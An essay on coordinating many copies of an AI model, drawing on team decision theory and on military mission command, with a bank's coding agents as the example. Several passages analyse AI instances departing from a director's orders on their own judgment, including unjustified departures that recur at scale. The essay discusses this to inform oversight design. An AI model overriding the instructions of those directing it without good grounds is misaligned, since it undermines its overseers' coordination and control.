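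Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, set out the general problem. Each team member chooses an action by applying a rule to its information, which is everything it has observed, remembered or heard from the others. The team chooses all the rules in advance to minimize the expected cost. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* compares such a team to a single rational person with imperfect recall, who makes each decision remembering only part of what they once knew. This also fairly describes one AI model running in many contexts.

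### Two copies with the same goal

Suppose two of the bank's instances each set how long a program waits before giving up on a payment. Let x₁ and x₂ be the settings that would suit the two programs best, in seconds above or below the usual wait. They are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The instances choose settings a₁ and a₂, and the bank's cost is

(a₁ − x₁)² + (a₂ − x₂)² + k(a₁ − a₂)².

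The first two terms penalize a wait that doesn't suit its own program. The third penalizes a mismatch between the programs, and k is the coupling.

If both instances know both values, the best choice for the first is

a₁ = ((1 + k)x₁ + kx₂)/(1 + 2k),

and the second does the same with x₁ and x₂ swapped. The expected cost is then 2k/(1 + 2k).

Now suppose each instance sees only its own value. Since x₂ is equally likely to be above or below zero, the first instance's best guess of the second's setting is zero. It therefore chooses a₁ to minimize (a₁ − x₁)² + ka₁², which gives a₁ = x₁/(1 + k). The second likewise chooses a₂ = x₂/(1 + k), and the expected cost is 2k/(1 + k). At k = 1, that is 1.00, compared with 0.67 when both instances see both values.

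For example, take k = 1, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1. With full information, the instances choose 1 and 0, at a cost of 3. With separate information, they choose 1 and −0.5, at a cost of 3.5. The second instance should have kept the usual wait because the first program needed a much longer one, but it could not know that.

These instances have identical goals, and each knows exactly what rule the other follows, so the second premise, that copies can predict each other, is as true as it could be. The first instance knows that the second will choose half of x₂, but it doesn't know x₂.

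A cleverer rule wouldn't lower the cost either. Ho and Chu prove a theorem that Radner published in *Team Decision Problems* in 1962. If the uncertain quantities are normally distributed, the cost is quadratic as it is here, and no member's action affects what another sees, then there is only one best set of rules, and those rules are linear. So a₁ = x₁/(1 + k) is the best possible rule for an instance that sees only x₁, and replacing both instances with a more capable model would leave the cost at 1.00.

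Ho and Chu call a set of rules member-by-member optimal if no member can improve the result by changing only its own rule. In the bank's currency problem, staying with euros is member-by-member optimal because either instance would cause a loss by switching alone, even though switching together would be best. Members who agree completely about the goal can therefore settle on the worse option. The theorem also rules this out for waiting times, because only one set of rules is member-by-member optimal there.

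The cost of separate information is the difference between the two expected costs, 2k²/((1 + k)(1 + 2k)). It is 0.015 when k is 0.1 and 0.33 when k is 1, and it approaches 1 as coupling grows. The two instances should exchange their values only if doing so adds no more than this difference to the total cost. Communication does add to the cost for language-model agents, since Anthropic observes that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it.

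### When the director's reports are old

A director could close the gap if it knew both values at the moment of decision. Suppose it has only earlier reports, each with a correlation of r to the present value. An r of 1 means nothing has changed since the report, and an r of 0 means the report is useless.

The director's best estimate of each value is r times the report. The reports account for a share r² of the variation in the present values, and the director handles that share as well as anyone could, at a cost of 2kr²/(1 + 2k). It misses everything that has happened since, which adds 2(1 − r²). Local action therefore has the lower expected cost when

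r² < (1 + 2k)/(1 + k)².

The instances do better on their own than under the director once r falls below 0.87 at k = 1, or below 0.6 at k = 4.

To turn these figures into delays, suppose the correlation falls by 5% every minute.

| Coupling k | Cost with both values known | Cost with own value only | Local action wins when r is below | Delay at which it starts to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.996 | 5 seconds |
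| 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 2.8 minutes |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 10 minutes |
| 20 | 0.98 | 1.90 | 0.30 | 23 minutes |

If conditions changed twice as fast, each delay in the last column would be half as long, so fast change favors local action. Strong coupling favors the center because an instance that can't see the other one has to stay close to the usual setting to avoid a mismatch. At k = 20 it moves only a twenty-first of the way toward the setting its own program needs, so it benefits little from its up-to-date information. A director with a ten-minute queue would lose its advantage at k = 4 but not at k = 20.

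The two instances don't have to choose between an old plan and their own eyes, though. Suppose the director works out the best plan from the old reports and sends each instance its part. Each instance then compares the present value with what its old report predicted, and adjusts its setting by 1/(1 + k) of the difference. Radner's theorem covers this case too, and the expected cost is

r² × 2k/(1 + 2k) + (1 − r²) × 2k/(1 + k).

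At k = 1 and r = 0.87, where the director alone and the instances alone both cost 1.00, the combination costs 0.75. It costs less than either for any r between 0 and 1, as long as there is some coupling. At k = 4 and r = 0.6, it costs 1.34 instead of 1.60. Each instance has to adjust only partly to its new information, because adjusting fully would fit its own program perfectly but would risk a larger mismatch with the other instance.

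### When one instance's action changes what another sees

Neither instance's waiting time affects what the other observes. In most real work, though, one instance's edits become part of what the next instance reads, which makes even tiny team problems hard.

*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) gives the classic example. Two controllers try to bring a number to zero. The first sees the number exactly but incurs a penalty for every change it makes. The second can change the number without penalty but sees it only through random noise. The team's total penalty is the first controller's penalty plus the square of the final number.

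Suppose the starting number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the first controller incurs a penalty of 0.01 times the square of its change. If the second controller also knew the starting number, the first could do nothing and the second could subtract the number exactly, with no penalty. If the second doesn't know it, the best pair of linear rules gives a penalty of 0.99. Under linear rules, the first controller can leave the number nearly unchanged, so that noise keeps the second from subtracting it exactly, or it can remove nearly all of the number and incur the penalty for that change.

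Witsenhausen found a better method. The first controller moves the number to +10 or −10, depending on its sign. The second then only has to distinguish two values 20 units apart, which it can do almost without error despite the noise. The expected cost falls to about 0.40. The first controller's move both changes the number and communicates information about it. One of the bank's instances could do something similar by adding "cents" to the name of the function it changed.

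Before Witsenhausen, some people had conjectured that linear rules were always best for problems of this kind. That is true for a single controller that remembers everything it has seen, but not for two controllers, even when they share a goal and make only two decisions in total. Using more than two target values improves the result further. Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists but couldn't find it. He expected such problems to matter in practice when control stations are far apart and the links between them are slow, noisy or expensive, as in space missions and air traffic control.

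Ho and Chu found that the difficulty goes away if a later member knows everything known to the earlier members whose actions affect it. The later member can then work out what they did, because the team agreed on the rules in advance. With normal variables and a quadratic cost, linear rules are again best. Copies' ability to predict each other is most useful in this case, since an instance that has read a colleague's whole context could reconstruct much of what the colleague did and why. However, Ho and Chu note that the deduction fails when members choose partly at random. Language models normally do this, so an instance would also need a record of the colleague's actions.

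### Why planning for separate instances is so hard

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much harder planning becomes when decisions are made separately. They studied tasks with a limited number of steps, in which actions change the situation with known probabilities. If one planner sees the whole situation at each step, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the planner sees only part of the situation, the problem is probably much harder, though nobody had proved this when they wrote.

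"The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes" proves that when two or more agents see different things, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the best plan in every case. If an assumption that most theorists accept is correct, even exponential time isn't always enough. Both results hold even when the agents' combined observations reveal the whole situation. In that case, a director that received all the observations at every step could find the best plan in polynomial time, although it would have no more information than the agents have between them.

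Part of the reason is that each agent needs a plan that gives an action for every history it might observe. With two possible observations at each step, a ten-step task has 1,023 possible histories, counting the empty one at the start. If there are two possible actions, each agent has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible plans. A single planner can work out the best action for one situation at a time, but separate agents can't, because an agent's best action after one history depends on what the others would do after every history they might have seen.

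The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a floor. Two agents each learn one location on a grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's location. If the locations are the same, the tiles must match, and if they are neighbors, the tiles must fit together. A director who knew both locations would need only two suitable tiles. The separate agents can be sure of succeeding only if they both use the same plan for the entire floor, and a short description can specify a floor so large that nobody could find a plan for it in practice. Two copies that searched in exactly the same way would still have to find a plan, although they would both find the same one.

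Problems with only one round of decisions can be hard too. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts Radner's simple linear rules with a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that the general one-round team problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

These results concern finding the exact best plan in the worst case. They don't show that a typical task is hard, or that separate instances will perform badly with a plan that is merely good. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of problems that range from the full difficulty down to polynomial time. They studied, among other cases, agents whose actions don't affect each other's part of the situation and agents whose observations are independent. An engineer who divides a task to have these properties may make planning much easier as well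 as reduce coupling.

The results also do not show that a real director would do better. In the easy version of the problem, the central planner receives every observation immediately and without effort, while a real director has to wait for reports and read them. Separate instances may also have done the difficult planning beforehand, for example in training that prepares them to act on their own.

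### Finding the facts that matter

A team could avoid most of these problems by putting all its information in one place, but that takes effort even when every member is loyal. Thomas Marschak's *Organization Structure* (2006) surveys models of organizations whose members follow the rules like "well-programmed robots". Even these members must spend effort to learn about their surroundings, send messages and use what they receive. Collecting everything at the center would be wasteful, because much of the information doesn't affect the decision.

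Sometimes a very short message is enough. Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, studied enterprises that share resources and a common goal. When there are many enterprises, a single exchange of prices and demands gets close to the best possible allocation. The bank could share out time on its test servers this way. Each instance would request a number of hours at a given price, and nobody would need to read its code.

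The switch from euros to cents is harder because nobody knows in advance that the currency unit is the fact to report. Marschak's survey describes a procedure that might help. The center announces a proposal, and each member checks it against its private information and answers yes or no. If the director announced that the function would now return cents, the instance repairing the invoice program could object, and the director wouldn't have to read the invoice code. But if the bank's thousand instances each made one proposal every ten minutes, every instance would have 100 proposals a minute to check. The bank would probably have to limit the procedure to changes to shared functions.

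The procedure also relies on each instance recognizing that what it knows is important. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this ability, based on what psychologists call a hidden profile experiment. Groups of four agents running the same model chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. The facts that all four agents knew favored the wrong option. Individual agents also held facts that no other agent had, and these should have led the group to the right option. The test ran 400 episodes for each model, and in each episode the agents discussed the choice and then voted.

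Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the agents could weigh the evidence. Groups failed because they didn't pool it, although they were free to talk. Anthropic compares this to human discussions, in which people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree.

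This is strong evidence against the idea that copies pass on what they know without loss. The agents in each group had the same weights and needed to exchange only a few facts, yet most groups got the answer wrong. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can remove much of the loss. Anthropic designed the test so that the shared facts would mislead, and the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where shared facts mislead less often. But four agents discussing one decision have an easier task than a thousand instances whose combined knowledge can't fit into a single context.

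Making agents trust each other more wouldn't fix the problem by itself. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 made the right decision about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Giving more weight to a lone dissenter helps when the dissenter has the decisive fact but hurts when the dissenter is wrong. Copies with a common goal could trust each other more than strangers could, but they would still need to notice when an honest colleague's report was out of date.

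## Giving intent instead of orders: the doctrine of mission command

In the waiting-time example, the two instances did best when they combined an old central plan with what each could see for itself. Armies have tried something similar for about two centuries, because a battle often changes before news of it reaches headquarters. Under their doctrine of mission command, a commander explains the intended result of an operation and the reason for it, and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

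Prussian officers began to develop the idea after Napoleon defeated their army at Jena in 1806. They saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, applied this to how orders were written. *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) quotes his 1869 advice to "order no more than is absolutely necessary" and not to plan beyond what one can foresee. Moltke wanted the highest commanders to give the shortest and most general orders, with each level below adding detail. He also warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes on more work than he can finish, much like the bank's overloaded director. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations in 1888.

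American regulations of 1905 similarly said that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) gives the reason: "No single person is ever sufficiently informed to make every important decision", and no one could keep up with the number of decisions. It defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

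NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022) summarizes the idea as "centralized intent and decentralized execution", but *AJP-3*, NATO's 2025 doctrine for conducting operations, uses the phrase "centralized planning". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects that this wording makes the doctrine nearly meaningless, since even Russia's rigid command style leaves execution to subordinates. If the bank's director gives forty instances a finished plan, they are following orders, however much freedom they have over the details.

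The military historian Martin van Creveld argued more generally in *Command in War* (1985) that an army with too little information for its task can either seek more or arrange to need less. Seeking more requires extra channels and a larger headquarters, which then has more reports to process. An army can need less by making its soldiers' actions very simple, as the Greek phalanx did. It can also divide the task into parts that separate forces can handle mostly by themselves, which van Creveld thought was the best choice at any level of technology. Similarly, the bank's director could try to read more of its instances' 100 million tokens or divide the work so that it rarely needs to.

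### Intent, task, limits and resources

A commander's intent states the purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the situation that should exist at the end. The U.S. Army wants it to fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The rest of the order assigns each unit its task, stressing the reason for it, and sets limits where units must act together. The commander also provides the forces, supplies, information and time that the task needs, and chooses which decisions to keep at the top.

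For example, when a hill is the best position for protecting a regiment's left flank, a commander could order a battalion either to occupy the hill or to protect the flank. If the regiment then moves forward, a battalion told only to occupy the hill stays there, even though it no longer protects anyone, while a battalion that knows the purpose can move too.

The U.S. Army also says subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use their initiative and depart from a plan that no longer fits the situation. They should ask whether doing so serves the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the whole operation's coordination. If there is time, they should contact the commander first. If they can't, or if an opportunity would disappear while they waited, they must act and report later.

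In the waiting-time example, the stronger the coupling, the less each instance should adjust its part of the old plan to fit what it now sees. A subordinate can tell from the purpose which way to adjust, but it must also know how strong the coupling is to decide how much.

In the bank's currency problem, the choice is all or nothing. Suppose the director has ordered everyone to keep euros, and one instance finds a good reason to switch its function to cents. Let q be the chance that the invoice instance will also switch. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for two switches, 8 for none and minus 50 for a mismatch, the expected payoff is 60q − 50 for switching and 8 − 58q for obeying. The instance should depart from the order only if q is above 0.49. If the invoice instance hasn't seen the same evidence, q is probably close to zero, and the first instance should send a message instead of editing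 its function, even if it has a very good reason to switch.

### Sicily in 1943 and the Saar in 1870

On the night of July 9, 1943, the United States sent 3,400 paratroopers to Sicily to form a buffer ahead of a landing by sea. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. According to the U.S. Army, small groups of survivors attacked whatever enemy forces they found instead of spending hours regrouping. They cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and neutralized 16 pillboxes that controlled key roads. Some German reports overstated the paratroopers' numbers tenfold, and some defenders stayed in their positions or surrendered to much smaller forces.

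The Army uses this story to promote its doctrine, and nobody can know how well the paratroopers would have done if they had regrouped first. But initiative worked because almost any attack behind the beaches served the purpose, and a roadblock in one place didn't spoil an ambush in another. The scattering even helped, because it made the force look larger.

Moltke's plan for August 1870, at the start of the Franco-Prussian War, depended much more on timing. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, he meant to cross the river Saar on a wide front on August 9, pin down the French army and send forces around its flanks. In a telegram of August 4, quoted on the same site, he wrote that he wanted to bring the movements of his Second and Third Armies "into consonance". General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who commanded the First Army, wanted the glory of attacking first. He disobeyed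 Moltke's directives and sent his men south onto the Second Army's roads, which enraged that army's commander, Prince Friedrich Karl.

On August 6, Prussian scouts found French troops on the heights near Spicheren and took them for a rearguard covering a retreat. One of Steinmetz's divisions, the nearest infantry, attacked them and found itself fighting a full French corps. Other Prussian units marched toward the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, and together they won. But the French fell back from the Saar, so Moltke could no longer trap them there. He later removed Steinmetz for insubordination, according to Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*. The Prussians recovered, and by August 18 a series of battles near Metz had closed the French army's road to Verdun, according to Chemins de mémoire's *The Battle of Saint-Privat*.

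Steinmetz's move fails the U.S. Army's tests. Moltke did want to beat the French, but nothing had made the orders obsolete, and the risk to the wider plan was large. Yet the same boldness had served Prussia well four years earlier, in the 1866 war against Austria. WEHD's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz* describes how he won three battles on three successive days and opened the way through the mountains, even though a rival Prussian general had lost nearby. That success depended much less on what his neighbors did than his move against the French did.

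### Whether control should vary

In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Hill, then a professor at the U.S. Army War College, and Niemi, then an Army colonel, argue that the U.S. military was wrong to treat delegation as the starting point for all command. In their view, the Prussians delegated because the communications of the time couldn't carry detailed orders throughout a battle. They think commanders in other conditions should first ask where control belongs.

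They point out that the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman maniple would have fallen apart if their men had made independent decisions. Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden also won battles by bringing his formations under tighter control, which let them mass their musket fire. Quick decisions are not always better either. The Roman general Fabius wore down Hannibal by refusing to fight a decisive battle.

Hill and Niemi's main argument is that modern sensors can give almost anyone the facts of a situation, but few people have the talent to understand what to do about them. Defenders of mission command hope that subordinates who know the intent will act as their superior would with the same information. Hill and Niemi reply that most officers are neither brilliant nor foolish, so their judgments will vary and their actions will diverge. They would connect each decision to whoever understands it best,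 whether at the front or far away. When Apollo 13's astronauts needed a makeshift air filter, for example, engineers on the ground helped them design it.

Hill and Niemi call their alternative flexive command. How much to delegate depends on how fast decisions have to be made, whether anyone can slow that pace, how complex the problems are, how difficult communication is, and the strategic consequences of failure. Poor communications and many fast-moving operations favor delegation. A naval blockade that could start a nuclear war calls for control from the top, however good the captains are.

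The U.S. Army's 2019 manual accepts much of this. Crossing a river under fire or landing troops by helicopter may need tight control, while a pursuit usually needs less. NATO also adapts its approach to the type of force. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AJP-3.3 bite size doctrine* explains that NATO prefers centralized control with decentralized execution for air operations, because the speed and reach of aircraft make misdirection especially harmful.

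Defenders of mission command still have a reason to make delegation the default. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* treats centralization as a spectrum, but also argues that an army can't build a culture of initiative once fighting has begun. A general can take back control in minutes, but officers who have never made their own decisions can't learn to that quickly. The article also cites Ukraine's defense in the early months of Russia's invasion, when observers credited mission command for the Ukrainians' greater agility. This is some evidence for delegation, but the two armies differed in many other ways.

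The doctrine is also hard to judge by the results of armies that profess it. In an article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, Army General Stephen Townsend admitted that many soldiers find mission command "confusing or insincere", because what commanders do can differ greatly from what the doctrine prescribes. Good networks can make this worse when senior officers are tempted to use them to supervise from afar.

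The argument about habits is weaker for AI instances. If a model is trained to be good at both following a detailed plan and choosing its own method, the bank can switch a thousand instances between them by changing their instructions.

### Which conditions copies meet

Hill and Niemi's argument about talent is also much weaker for copies of one AI. The bank's instances are all about equally capable, so with the same information, a worker would decide about as well as the director. Defenders of mission command hope for the same from human subordinates.

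Copies of a model also start with a common professional language, which armies take years to develop. The U.S. Army uses schooling and written doctrine to give soldiers one, so that even hastily assembled units can work together. An army commander must also judge each subordinate's competence before delegating, while the bank can test one model and apply the result to every instance. However, any weakness the test misses will also be in every instance.

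The lack of rivalry would also help. The U.S. Air Force strategist John Boyd, whom *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes, compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave the method open. Copies with the same goal should find this contract easy to keep, because none of them would want to reach the enemy before the others, as Steinmetz did, or avoid a sensible risk to protect its career.

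But sharing weights isn't enough for an instance to know when an order is obsolete. It also has to know what assumptions the order was based on, whether they still hold and what the other instances are doing. The scouts at Spicheren mistook a corps for a rearguard because that was a plausible conclusion from what they could see, not because they had a selfish motive. A capable AI could make the same kind of mistake. NATO warns that units acting on their own without knowing the full situation may fire on their own side.

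In a large population, even rare mistakes happen often. If each of the bank's thousand instances makes a decision every ten minutes, and one decision in a thousand wrongly treats an order as obsolete, an instance will depart from its orders without justification every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. If the mistakes come from a misleading sentence that every instance reads, hundreds of instances might depart from their orders at once.

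Copies may also interpret an unclear intent differently. The bank's engineers want no customer to notice a change. An instance working on invoices could take this to mean that every total must stay the same, even those with rounding errors. One working on the login page might think only of how the page looks. A third might correct the rounding errors, assuming customers won't mind a more accurate bill. The three have identical weights, but each reads the intent alongside different code. An order with conflicting instructions leaves even more room for different interpretations.

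### An order rewritten for forty instances

Military writers have already considered mission orders for machines. Air University's *Mission Command*, a list of officers' papers, includes a 2020 proposal by Lieutenant Colonel Eric Steele to direct drone swarms through pre-programmed mission profiles or AI algorithms. A pre-programmed profile covers only the situations its programmers foresaw. Language-model instances can also work from a purpose stated in ordinary words, as human officers do.

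The U.S. Army's model of a good order is a letter that Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War. Grant explained that he wanted all parts of the Union army to work together toward a common center. Sherman was to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army, go as far into enemy country as he could and damage its war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan early. Sherman sent one within a week, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks.

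A similar order to forty instances working on the bank's payments module might read:

> The bank is moving all its programs from euros with decimals to whole cents, so that rounding errors stop and every customer gets a correct bill. Other groups are converting the invoice and reporting programs at the same time. Convert the payments module and get it passing its tests by 18:00. Choose your own method, but claim each file in the shared list before you edit it. You have two test servers. Do not touch live customer data. Do not change what a shared function returns until every group that uses it has marked itself ready. This plan assumes that the invoice group will finish by 15:00 and that no outside company reads our payment files. If you find either is false, change the plan yourselves where the change affects only your own files and you can undo it, and record what you did. For anything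 else, stop that part of the work and ask. Before you edit anything, write down what your group will do and what you expect the other groups to do.

The purpose and the mention of other groups correspond to Grant's common center. The rule about claiming files has no equivalent in his letter because he was writing to one person, whereas forty copies that read the same text might all begin with the same file.

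The order also lists its assumptions, so that an instance can check specific facts instead of relying on a general feeling that things have changed. The list will miss anything its writer didn't think of. *Commander's Intent*, a translated German text on writing orders, advises officers to write as if a messenger with a correction would never arrive. This is good advice for orders to AI instances too, since an instance in the middle of a long task may read a correction too late.

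The instruction to stop and ask departs from military doctrine. When soldiers are unsure whether to contact their commander or seize an opportunity, the U.S. Army wants them to act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent, because an opportunity in battle may never return. But the bank's instances can usually get an answer in seconds or minutes, and in that time a wrong change to a shared function could send out thousands of bad bills.

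A written plan serves the same purpose as Sherman's reply, which let Grant check that Sherman had understood him. At ten seconds per plan, the director would need almost three hours to read a thousand separate plans, but only about four minutes to read 25, one from each group of forty. It could compare them and discover that the payments group plans to switch at noon while the invoice group expects euros until 15:00. If the director and all 25 groups misread the goal in the same way, the comparison probably wouldn't reveal the mistake.

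## Shared battlefield data and the pull toward micromanagement

Mission command developed in armies whose generals could see little of a battle and reach few of the soldiers in it. In the late 1990s, some American officers expected computer networks to solve both problems. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka called this idea network-centric warfare in the January 1998 issue of the magazine *Proceedings*. They wanted the military to think less about separate ships, tanks and aircraft and more about the network connecting them. Admiral William Owens had similar hopes and titled his 2000 book *Lifting the Fog of War*.

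In AFCEA's *Network-Centric Warfare Offers Warfighting Advantage*, an article for a military electronics association, Garstka lists the steps by which a network should help, as the Defense Department gave them to Congress in 2001:

1. A good network lets units share more information.
2. Sharing makes the information better and gives everyone a common picture of the situation.
3. With a common picture, units can coordinate themselves, and commanders can decide faster.
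4. The force therefore fights much better.

Self-synchronization means that units coordinate themselves. According to *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age*, scattered forces with better information than the enemy can organize themselves to carry out urgent tasks. Similarly, the argument about copies of one AI is that instances with the same goal and information can organize themselves.

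Washington Technology's *Just-in-time warfare* (1997) reported that supporters compared a networked military to Wal-Mart, whose stores and suppliers shared sales data. But Wal-Mart's managers had used their network to make more of the stores' decisions at headquarters, an early sign that networks might centralize military decisions rather than delegate them.

### Where networks helped

The best evidence for the idea comes from air combat exercises in the mid-1990s. The U.S. Air Force compared two groups of F-15C fighters, one that shared data automatically over datalinks and one whose pilots could only talk by radio. Over more than 12,000 flights, the fighters with datalinks had a kill ratio (enemy aircraft shot down for each one lost) more than two and a half times as high. In another exercise, British Tornados with datalinks beat F-15Cs without them by about four to one. Until then, the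 best British pilots had managed only a draw against F-15Cs.

The British pilots also used new tactics, so the datalink may not explain all of their improvement. But the F-15C trials compared the same type of aircraft with and without the link over hundreds of engagements. The results fit the theory well for small groups of pilots who mainly need to know where everyone is.

In a later Army exercise, by contrast, the network helped by giving commanders better information and carrying their decisions quickly. The ground units didn't have to coordinate themselves. A radar aircraft detected a column at night, and a drone confirmed that it was hostile. The brigade commander consulted the division commander and chose an air attack. An airborne controller used a datalink to point the F-16s to their targets, and the first wave put two battalions out of action.

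The theory also had trouble with opponents who hid. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes noted that Cebrowski and Garstka used business studies to support their claims about war. But an enemy, unlike most Wal-Mart customers, will try to deceive the other side's computers.

In the summer of 2002, the U.S. military tested its new methods in Millennium Challenge, a huge war game that combined live forces with simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the enemy commander. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid interception, then attacked with missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organizers restored the ships so that the exercise could continue. Van Riper later gave up his command, complaining that they had restricted what he could do. A simulated attack can't prove how a real fleet would have done, but it showed how much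 the theory depended on seeing the enemy.

### Takur Ghar, March 2002

During Operation Anaconda, American commanders wanted an observation post on Takur Ghar, a 10,000-foot mountain in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda fighters had already hidden a heavy machine gun and bunkers on the summit. *Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) reconstructs the battle from interviews, headquarters logs and video, and the Department of Defense's *Executive Summary of the Battle of Takur Ghar* (2002) gives the approximate times.

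| Time on March 4 | What the Americans knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 3:00 | Intelligence images and a gunship's sensors had not revealed the fighters. | A rocket hit the first helicopter, and Petty Officer Neil Roberts fell out onto the summit. |
| 5:00 | A gunship crew thought they could see Roberts among four to six other people. | His team flew back to rescue him, but withdrew down the slope after one man fell and two were wounded. |
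| 5:45 | Headquarters wanted a group of Rangers to land away from the summit. The Rangers never got the message and thought the team was still at the top. | Fighters brought down the Rangers' helicopter, and four men died in it or beside it. |

Seven Americans died in all. No surveillance aircraft was above the summit when Roberts fell, but a Predator drone later sent live video to several headquarters. Milani found that senior officers assumed the video gave them a better understanding of the battle than commanders closer to it had. They took control from the tactical commander. According to SOFREP's *Takur Ghar special operations technology became disabler*, these officers were in Oman, hundreds of miles away, while the ground commander could see the mountain from his vehicle.

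The military could send video of the mountain to another country but could not relay a new landing site to a helicopter flying to the mountain. Faulty radio equipment caused that failure, and a local commander might have had the same trouble, so it is hard to say how much harm the change of command did.

People who saw the shared video could also misread it. Singer (2009), in *Tactical Generals*, describes how American commanders in the same operation watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and mistook them for Americans, because the original plan had led them to expect Americans there. Singer also quotes a division officer, Major Louis Bello, who warned that commanders watching live video are tempted to neglect whatever is outside the picture.

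The drone was more useful to the people on the mountain. Thompson reports in *Phantom of Takur Ghar* that its crew unexpectedly provided close air support to the team on the ground. The same aircraft also contributed to distant officers' decision to take over.

### Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks could follow every American unit on an electronic map called Blue Force Tracker. Early in the fighting, he saw no Iraqi units near parts of the Army's V Corps and concluded that those parts were idle. Singer writes that Franks angrily confronted the commander of his land forces. The American units were in fact fighting one of the toughest battles of the invasion, against teams of Saddam Fedayeen, an Iraqi militia. The teams were too small to have their own symbols on the map.

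Headquarters had a better overall view of the American army than any front-line unit, but it could not see a battle that was obvious to the soldiers there. The bank's director had a similar problem with the summary that left out the currency unit.

Senior officers didn't always intervene when they could. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, note that the whole chain of command could watch the 1st Marine Division's advance in 2003. The network would have allowed headquarters to control the division in detail, but the commander's superiors chose to leave him free. A German division commander in 1940 had the same freedom partly because his superiors lacked the technology to control him that closely.

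Garstka remained optimistic after the invasion. In Route Fifty's *Net-centric approach proven in Iraq* (2004), he said that findings from six case studies supported the theory. But the studies weren't finished, and even if networked units fought better, that alone wouldn't show that they had coordinated themselves.

### Why a clearer view invites intervention

A network that gives a captain the general's view of the battlefield also lets the general follow what the captain sees and send him orders. Senior officers were directing operations from a distance long before drones. In the Crimean War, British generals used the telegraph to send daily plans to the front. In 1975, during the rescue of the American cargo ship *Mayaguez*, the commander on the scene got so much advice from Washington that he turned off his radios.

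Singer calls a senior officer who takes over small decisions a "tactical general". One four-star general proudly described watching two hours of drone video, then ordering an airstrike and even choosing the size of the bomb. He would be held responsible if the strike killed civilians, so he wanted to make sure it went as he intended. Singer also thinks some generals miss the fighting they did when they were young. A general has a good reason to intervene when events change quickly, since nobody knows his intent better than he does.

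Delay and overload are among the familiar harms of micromanagement. An Air Force officer recalled having information that could have saved lives, but "it sat in someone’s e-mail queue for six hours". While the four-star general was choosing a bomb, he wasn't working on strategy, and the junior officers whose job he had taken couldn't do his strategic work for him. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Nanomanagement a challenge to those combating terrorism* adds that people under constant observation spend time on reports, take fewer risks and pass more decisions upward. A commander who intervenes can therefore end up with more requests to answer.

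A network can also let several commanders direct the same subordinate. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received orders from three senior commanders. One told him to seize a town 50 miles away, another to seize only the road outside it, and the third to patrol no more than five miles from his base. He had to choose, and he seized the town. The divergence came from commanders who could all reach him, rather than from subordinates acting separately, which is the usual cause.

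A shared picture need not lead to central control. *Network-Enabled Capabilities* (Wells, 2004) describes an exercise in which American and European officers saw the same display. Some Americans thought it would let low-level units coordinate without waiting for orders, while some European leaders liked it because senior officers could make more of the decisions. Wells, then a senior Pentagon official, believed that doctrine, training and discipline could prevent meddling, and cited the U.S. Navy's system for delegating parts of a battle to different commanders.

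That example no longer holds up well. Kikuchi's *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (2024) cites two authors who complained in 2016 that the same system had become a tool for micromanagement, with staff at higher headquarters using chat messages to tell ships how to set their rudders and engines. Written doctrine evidently wasn't enough to prevent this once intervening had become so easy.

### The return to delegation

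The Air Force had long summarized its doctrine as "centralized control and decentralized execution". In April 2021, it changed this to "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution" and formally adopted mission command. Under the new wording, the top air commander still gives overall direction but can delegate planning and coordination to lower headquarters or other locations. The Navy had adopted mission command a year earlier.

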